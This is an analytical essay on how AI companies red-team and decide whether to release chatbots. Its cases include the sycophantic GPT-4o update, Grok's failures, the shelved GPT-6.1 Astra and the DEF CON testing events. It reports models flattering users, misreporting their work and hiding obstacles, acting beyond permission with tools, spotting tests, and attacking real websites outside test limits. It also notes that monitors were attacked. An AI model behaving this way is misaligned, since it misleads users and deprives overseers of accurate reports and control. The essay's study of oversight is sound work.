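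OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. This is partly convincing. A program can rerun thousands of old jailbreaks overnight, and some of the six months spent on GPT-4 probably went into working out how to test such a model, as Microsoft's red team also had to do. But automation saves the least time where people have to think of a new kind of failure or decide whether a medical answer is dangerous. The testers also complained about the quality of the work, which can't be judged by how many months or days it took. The testers were anonymous, and OpenAI was defending its own process.

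Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* connects the report with the departure of Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, who said when he left in 2024 that safety was losing out to new products. His complaint makes the testers' account more plausible, though he left before the tests took place.

Companies sometimes delay a release. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed a model that people would be able to download and run themselves. The launch had been due the following week, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Altman wanted more safety tests because once the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) were public, "they can't be pulled back". ChatGPT, by contrast, runs on OpenAI's own computers, so the company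 can restore an earlier version in about a day. That limits the harm from a mistake, and may also make it easier to launch an update that some people have doubts about.

### How user ratings became part of ChatGPT's training

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT for most users in early 2025. OpenAI had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. After the April 2025 update, it became noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

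OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

In an invented example of how this could go wrong, a user asks ChatGPT whether to put all her savings into a shop that sells only left-handed scissors. An honest reply that points out the risk scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on predicted user ratings. A flattering reply that calls the plan brilliant scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 on predicted ratings.

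| Weight given to user ratings | Score of the honest reply | Score of the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

At a weight of 20%, training still favours honesty. A second change that adds another 20 percentage points would make it favour flattery, although either change would have looked harmless when tested alone. OpenAI's changes were more varied, and included better use of memory and fresher data. Its early assessment was that each change had seemed beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic, partly by weakening the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

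This was OpenAI's second explanation. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The two explanations are compatible, since a thumbs up records how someone feels about an answer within seconds of reading it. The scissors enthusiast may feel differently a year later, but she won't go back and change her rating.

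ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. Testers with new accounts would have missed this effect.

### The review before the April launch

OpenAI reviewed an update in several ways before releasing it. The table lists what each review examined and what the company has disclosed about the result.

| Review | What it examined | Result for the April update |
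|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness, on prepared sets of questions | Generally good |
| Spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it at length | Some testers thought it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus some high-stakes questions | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Red teaming | Known harms and new risks, for frontier models and risky new features | OpenAI doesn't say whether it did any |
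| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | The small group who tried it seemed to like it |

OpenAI reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for products that introduced new risks. It expected this update to be "fairly subtle", so it may well have skipped red teaming. More attacks by testers posing as criminals would probably not have helped anyway, because the people at risk were users who meant no harm but had a bad idea or a low mood. To find the fault, a tester had to play one of these users and notice that the chatbot agreed too readily.

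OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though staff had discussed the danger in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as mirroring a user's mood and emotional reliance on a chatbot, but nobody had yet turned that work into a test that an update had to pass. Staff could have built a simple test by writing 200 bad plans and false claims, giving each to the old and new versions, and counting how often each version agreed.

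The A/B test was not very independent evidence that the update was good, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs up and then checked whether users gave it one. If flattery raised the score in training, it would probably raise the score in the test too, making the fault look like an improvement. Side-by-side preference comparisons have the same weakness. Microsoft's Bing Chat could get 71% approval despite rare failures, but users may have approved of OpenAI's update because it flattered them.

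### Did OpenAI overrule a warning?

None of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

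Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, welcomed OpenAI's second explanation after finding the first one thin. He thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". He is right that the testers' doubts reached the people who made the decision, unlike the forum complaints that Bing Chat's developers missed. But the doubts were vague, and a manager who delayed every update that seemed slightly off to someone might never release anything. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers had similar feelings about updates that turned out fine.

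Before deciding whether to launch the update, OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them and run the same prompts on the old model. If the pattern was as strong as users soon found it, a few days of this would probably have turned the testers' unease into a specific complaint. Expert judgement is useful mainly because it can pick up things that the prepared tests don't measure, so good results on those tests are little reason to dismiss it.

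OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early use had made it clear that the model wasn't behaving as the company wanted. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The monitoring after launch worked quite well, but users didn't know they were trying out a new version because OpenAI hadn't announced the update.

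### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat deception, made-up facts, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, improve its other evaluations, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

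The promise to block launches addresses what went wrong in April, but OpenAI didn't say how strong an impression has to be to justify a delay, or who can insist on one. The volunteer phase may help because volunteers can explain what they dislike. But they are likely to be enthusiasts, and some may enjoy being flattered. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised in its first post, is sensible but slow, since a week-long test can't measure a user's satisfaction after six months.

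There is some evidence of improvement. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reported a sycophancy score of 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early measurements of real use, sycophantic replies had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These are the company's own figures, and they reflect better training as well as better testing. They show that OpenAI now measures sycophancy both before and after release.

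OpenAI has also changed how it communicates about updates. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October 2026, is a full safety report on a monthly update, with separate sections on mental health, deceptive interactions with users and conversations that users had flagged. In April 2025, a similar update got a few lines of release notes. None of this shows what OpenAI does when a tester is uneasy but the metrics are good, which is the situation the promises were meant for.

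### Grok and the limits of testing a model

OpenAI described the tests that failed, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has disclosed much less about two public failures of its chatbot, Grok.

xAI's chatbot, Grok, replies to users' posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised a few days later. It blamed an update to code that ran before the language model received a post, and said the model itself was not the cause. For 16 hours, the update had restored old instructions to Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok therefore wrote extremist replies in threads of extremist posts.

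If this is right, xAI could have red-teamed the model for months without finding the fault. It needed to test the whole system again after the change, and did not mention doing so in its explanation. It had good reason to be careful, because in May 2025 Grok had kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed that on an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions that bypassed its review process, and promised stricter checks.

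xAI said it had put the old instructions back into use by mistake, but the company had written them deliberately, because somebody there wanted a bot that didn't mind giving offence. A tester who objected to that style would have been objecting to the product's design. xAI released its next model, Grok 4, a day after the posts, but did not publish the model card summarising Grok 4's safety tests until August.

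The second failure was closer to a product choice. Around the start of 2026, X users asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or partly undressed. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. In January, X restricted image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Days later, it said it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from making edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

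Asking an image editor to undress someone is an obvious test, and a red team would probably try it in the first hour. Either nobody ran such a test, or the testers found the problem and the company launched anyway, or a later change weakened the safeguards. xAI hasn't published enough to tell which. It had offered a "spicy" mode for sexual content since the summer of 2025, so it didn't regard all sexual images as faults. Its rules did forbid sexual images of children, so the safeguards failed there by the company's own standard. The company's first response, charging for the feature, also suggests a commercial decision, because a charge reduces the number of people who can misuse a feature but doesn't make the misuse more acceptable.

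### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons, reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Mint. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

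Jain described a trade-off between staying within a task's limits and avoiding what OpenAI calls laziness. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to book a flight and the airline's website rejects her card. A lazy agent gives up, while an overeager one finds another card in her files and pays with it. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy, so a test that counted only finished tasks might have shown an improvement, much as the A/B test did for GPT-4o.

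This time OpenAI stopped the release because of the regression. In early 2025, it had used its tests for deception mainly to track progress. After the GPT-4o update it promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and 16 months later it did so, the day before a developer conference where it had often presented new products. OpenAI was probably also influenced by public scrutiny, which gave it more to lose from releasing a model that goes beyond its instructions. The attack on Hugging Face had happened two months earlier, other organisations had since learned that OpenAI's agents had got into their websites, and both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had called for the industry to slow down.

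Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports Jain's remark that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models that reach users. A model that misses that bar and is shelved can still do damage inside the company, so the checks before internal use matter too. Many of the known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that it never meant to release.

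On November 17 OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which apparently means hiding obstacles that a model ran into. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a summary from the card saying that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

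That sounds like a milder form of one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had good reason to tolerate it, since the new model apparently hadn't got worse at most other things. But Jain gave no scores for GPT-6.1 in the Journal's story, so outsiders can't tell how much the two models differed or whether OpenAI changed its standard. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results somewhat less reassuring.

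### Why famous failures give no failure rate

GPT-6.1 Astra is an unusual case partly because the public heard about it. When testing works, the company normally repairs the fault or drops the version and users notice nothing, whereas screenshots of a fault that reaches the public can spread within hours. Anyone who judges red teaming by Tay, Bing Chat, Gemini's pictures and the flattering GPT-4o therefore leaves out most of its successes.

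Two imaginary companies show how much this can matter. Each has had ten public failures and has announced two occasions when testing stopped a release.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults before testing | 100 | 12 |
| Faults that testing found | 90 | 2 |
| Of these, faults that the company announced | 2 | 2 |
| Faults that reached the public | 10 | 10 |
| Share that testing found | 90% | 17% |

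Company A tests very well and Company B tests badly, but a newspaper reader would see the same thing in both cases, because the only difference is the 88 faults that Company A found and never mentioned.

Some failures after release also go unreported, which makes testing look more effective than it is. If Company B's customers had also met 40 serious faults that nobody reported, its tests would have found only 2 of 52, or about 4%. Slightly weaker sycophancy could easily have gone unreported, because people who enjoy a compliment have no reason to complain about it.

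The same bias affects evidence from published red-teaming exercises. Feffer and colleagues found that none of the six exercises in their 2024 survey had led a company to withhold its model. But companies usually describe their tests in documents that accompany a release, so an exercise that had stopped a release would have been less likely to appear in the survey. The finding is a fair criticism of what companies disclose, but it is weak evidence that red teaming never stops a release.

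Too few delays are publicly known, and their motives are too mixed, to show how test results affect release decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra after internal tests because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically for such a reason. In March, OpenAI had also shelved a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026), published by The Daily Perspective, a news site that has since closed, the age checks made too many errors and advisers feared for users' mental health, but the company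 also wanted to concentrate on other products. Both cases come from OpenAI, though its competitors may also stop releases without announcing it.

To supply the missing figures, a company would have to report how many versions reached the final review, how many it stopped and why, and how many it later withdrew. OpenAI has said that it made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but not how many candidates it rejected. A company would also have to say which versions count as candidates, because training produces many that nobody intends to release. If it counted all of those, it could claim to have stopped hundreds of unsafe models even if only one had been given a launch date.

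## Outside testers, staged release and audits

Outsiders may think of failures that a company's employees would miss, and they have less reason to keep quiet about them. But they usually see only what the company chooses to show them, and they can rarely make it fix anything.

### Thousands of testers at DEF CON

A public exercise can bring in people with more varied experience than a small team has. In August 2023, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran an exercise at DEF CON that *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) called the first public event of its kind. Each participant had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model from one of eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta (Crouse, 2023, *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*). SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states,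 according to the organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*.

The 2024 event was smaller and had a single target, OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,244 | 495 |
| Target | Models from eight developers | OLMo with a safety filter, WildGuard |
| Task | 21 set challenges | Find behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits |
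| Submissions | 6,384 | 200 |
| Outcome | 2,702 accepted | $7,400 paid out of a $10,000 prize fund |

Participants in a 2023 hacking competition found it fairly hard to make chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them state falsehoods. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports success rates of 76% for faulty maths, 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal information. These rates come from deliberate attempts to cause errors, so they don't measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. They do suggest that a company testing only for forbidden content would miss a more common problem.

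The format kept conversations short, which limited what people could find. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, or about nine each. If that includes the chatbots' replies, the average conversation had about five questions, far fewer than the 15 at which Microsoft had noticed trouble with Bing Chat.

Crouse reported that the organisers shared the data with the White House science office and a group of members of Congress. They also published a report, written partly by staff from Cohere and Google, which had both supplied models. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the authors as saying they worked independently, although companies and other partners saw the report before publication. The companies had taken part voluntarily, and nobody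 at the event could make them fix a fault.

### Why one bad answer was not enough in 2024

The organisers of the second event wanted evidence that a failure was systematic. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), staff from the Allen Institute and its partner, the UL Research Institutes, sent back most reports at the first check. The most common reason was that the participant had shown only one example of a known kind of failure.

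A single failure proves little because a chatbot's developer already expects some. Suppose the documentation says that a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests. Even if that is true, someone who tries 20 different harmful requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If 12 of the 20 get through, the claim is almost certainly false for requests of that kind, and the developer has something to correct.

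The organisers' software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't hide their failed attempts. This mattered because some reports contained claims that their own data contradicted.

Many hackers were used to computer security, where one working attack is enough. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his individual jailbreaks. On the first day, the judges introduced a $50 reward for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 reward for systematic failures. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the judges stopped paying for single ones by the end of the day. The engineer learned to collect better evidence and eventually earned $2,350.

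In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the winner of the prize for best single submission describes the aim as finding major flaws missing from the model's documentation. A policy researcher did this by showing that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. During the event, the judges changed the documentation to say that nobody should use the model for legal advice.

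The judges had more power to act than anyone at the 2023 event, but adding a sentence to the documentation doesn't stop the model from giving legal advice. McGregor and colleagues think such additions make harm much less likely among responsible users. This may be true of engineers who read the documentation, but someone using an app built on OLMo would probably never see it.

The event also exposed a fault in the system around the model. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. The judges had expected an automatic refusal and discovered the setting only while processing the reports. Participants couldn't see how the parts of the system fitted together.

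### The terms on which independent testers work

Specialist organisations can spend weeks on questions that a hacker cannot answer in an afternoon. OpenAI gave some of these organisations early versions of GPT-5, with and without its safeguards. Several could also read the model's written reasoning, which may show that it is deliberately doing badly on a test.

Outsiders who can't afford to run a test can still check the company's method. To estimate what a criminal could do with an open model, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible before releasing it. Outside reviewers recommended changes to this experiment, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

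OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, which treat the outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews testers' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contracts' wording would also let it withhold an embarrassing finding.

The company's promise not to tie payment to the results removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a tester who needs another contract still has a reason to be agreeable. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says the problem is "as always" money. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should make it less dependent on the companies it examines.

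METR used to get much less access from AI companies. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, METR seemed to get no more special access after it tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early 2023. By 2025, Anthropic was giving METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, as METR explained in a review of one of the company's risk reports.

Such access doesn't seem to have made METR uncritical. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that a later Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research. It criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Publicity may therefore have been enough to get an argument corrected, though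 this doesn't show that it could force a company to delay a product.

People who test a public chatbot without a contract are free to publish, but they may face legal action or lose access, as one laboratory that red-teamed OpenAI's models did. McGregor and colleagues want legal protection for independent testing, called a safe harbour, even where a company has no reporting programme. They point out that security researchers needed decades to build a productive relationship with software companies. A safe harbour would need conditions, such as prompt reporting, because criminals could also claim to be doing research.

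### When a test harms someone outside it

In 2026, outside testing itself caused some damage. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the limits of cybersecurity tests run by two outside organisations. In one case, the test was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't, and a model attacked a real website that it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. In the other, the testers had deliberately given the models internet access but hadn't told them exactly how they could use it. These incidents were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

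OpenAI said it would review how it and its partners set test limits, decide on internet access, handle passwords, monitor the model, and stop it. It also promised clearer rules for notifying people when something goes wrong. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests after similar incidents and had resumed them with new controls by the end of August.

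These precautions matter most for systems that can do more than write text. The furniture shop's chatbot, for example, can pay refunds, so its testers should use test accounts that can't move real money, and check that the accounts are separate before the attack starts.

### Causes that prompts can't reveal

Adding more testers and prompts may not explain why a chatbot fails. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. It accepts that prompting is useful, but argues that testers should also examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it.

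The argument draws on older forms of red teaming and on research into disasters such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Researchers found that ordinary routines contributed to those disasters, along with technical faults. Testing only the failed part would not have shown why people had come to accept the risk.

To find the organizational causes of a chatbot's failure, an investigator needs to read internal messages and talk to staff. Prompting ChatGPT could show that it agreed with bad plans after the April 2025 update, but not that OpenAI had trusted its A/B test over its uneasy testers. Similarly, no conversation with Bing Chat would have revealed that the complaint from India apparently never reached the right people.

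The critique also concerns who makes decisions. Public events usually invite people to judge a finished system, when it is too late to influence whether the company builds it or what it is meant to do. In the furniture shop's case, parents could have explained that advice about bookcases affects children's safety before anyone wrote the chatbot's instructions, but at a public event they could only report the bad advice.

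This approach has two drawbacks. Members of the public disagree about what a chatbot should do, as the dispute over Gemini's pictures showed, so somebody still has to choose. An inquiry into a company's culture is also harder to repeat than a test with 200 prompts. But neither is a good reason not to examine the organisation, especially after a failure that its own staff had noticed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

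Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company, so they could in principle see how it makes decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to host them in September 2026, with access similar to that of employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over publications. The companies feared that evaluators might take secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

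On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessors (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table shows what each arrangement covers.

| Host | Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
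|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months, with restrictions on publishing what staff say |
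| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But unlike a banking regulator, METR can't order the company to change its conduct and can only publish its findings.

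In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. They are short, restrict whom the evaluators can talk to, and don't cover the company's internal messages. No evaluator's main job is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase. It and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions. If this goes ahead, it could address the kind of decision that went wrong with GPT-4o.

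Access to staff also depends on whether they feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed this account. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who saw them may be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

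Evaluators may also lack independence from the companies they assess. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports both this arrangement and an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

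Most of these assessments concern severe dangers or models that act against instructions. An evaluator studying a training run for signs of deception would probably not notice that a chatbot gives poor advice about calf pain. So far, the new arrangements therefore do little for someone who wants a reliable answer.

### Promises and legal duties

The accord that President Trump presented at the White House on September 29, 2026 encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. It is voluntary, so a company can stop without breaking the law. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord. That may be true, since a company can appoint an outside evaluator without giving it the same access as an employee.

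The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with adversarial methods and document the work. Under the Act's timetable, this duty applied from August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce it with fines from August 2026. That gives a public authority some power to demand changes. But the Act lets a company use its own staff for the tests. The duty also falls on the model's developer, so it doesn't ensure that anyone tests the furniture shop's whole system.

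Illinois has an audit law, but the White House accord doesn't require outside audits nationwide. Even if a law requires an audit, a company that can choose the auditor, limit what the audit covers and keep the report secret may comply without telling the public much.

### Faults that appear only in use

Companies often argue that they can't find every fault before release because real users do things that no tester would think of. Good evidence supports a limited version of this claim. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on a task for a long time. Limited use by OpenAI's staff revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests.

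This example supports staged release, in which a company gives a product to larger and larger groups. But OpenAI found the failures when its own staff used the product, so the example doesn't show that the public had to encounter them first. Internal use can also be dangerous, as METR argued in a 2025 post about the limits of testing only before public release.

A staged release can miss a rare fault if the first group of users is too small. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations, and each user has ten conversations a day. If 1,000 people use it for a week, there is about an even chance that none of them will see the fault. With 100,000 people, about 70 conversations will go wrong, and with ten million, about 7,000 will. A first group of 100,000 is therefore large enough to reveal the fault while exposing far fewer people than a full release.

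A staged release is fair to users when they know they are trying an unfinished product and can easily decline. The company should first run the tests that don't require users, and it should add more users only after examining the results so far. The volunteer phase that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update could meet these conditions. The A/B test before that update did not, because the people in it didn't know they were trying a new version.

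A company passes risk to users when it leaves them to find faults its own staff could have found, as Microsoft did with long conversations in its preview of Bing Chat. It also does so when it keeps to a preset date for the next stage of release, whatever the first group of users reports.

Users who volunteer for a trial cannot consent on behalf of other people. The women whose photographs X users edited with Grok had not agreed to test anything, and many may not have used Grok at all. When a fault can harm people outside the trial, the company needs stronger safeguards before the first stage of release.

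### Hearing about a fault and undoing it

A staged release helps only if the company learns what went wrong. If one in 50 of the users who get the dangerous advice reports it, there is still about a one in four chance that the company will receive no report after 70 bad conversations. It therefore also needs to examine conversations, within the privacy limits its users have accepted.

Monitoring systems also need testing, because a company can't safely rely on them to catch what its tests missed unless somebody has tried to get past them. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to watch its internal AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR reports that they found previously unknown weaknesses in both companies' systems.

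User reports should reach the people who can fix the fault. If a father tells a furniture shop that its chatbot advised him to leave a bookcase unanchored, the shop should also tell the developer, because other shops that use the same model may have the same fault. McGregor and colleagues suggest a public database of AI flaws, like the one that already exists for software. They recognise that publishing a flaw can help attackers before anyone has fixed it. A developer could reduce this danger by warning its business customers first and publishing the details after the repair.

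Some faults have to be dealt with faster than a company can repair them. A company that might need to restore an old version of its model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, should keep that version ready and decide in advance who can order the switch, including at night and at weekends. The Allen Institute can't replace copies of OLMo that other people have downloaded, so it has to publish a better version and hope they switch.

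Restoring an old version doesn't undo what people have already done on the chatbot's advice. The bookcase will still be loose after the shop corrects its chatbot. To warn the father, the shop would need to know which customers received the bad advice and have a way to contact them.
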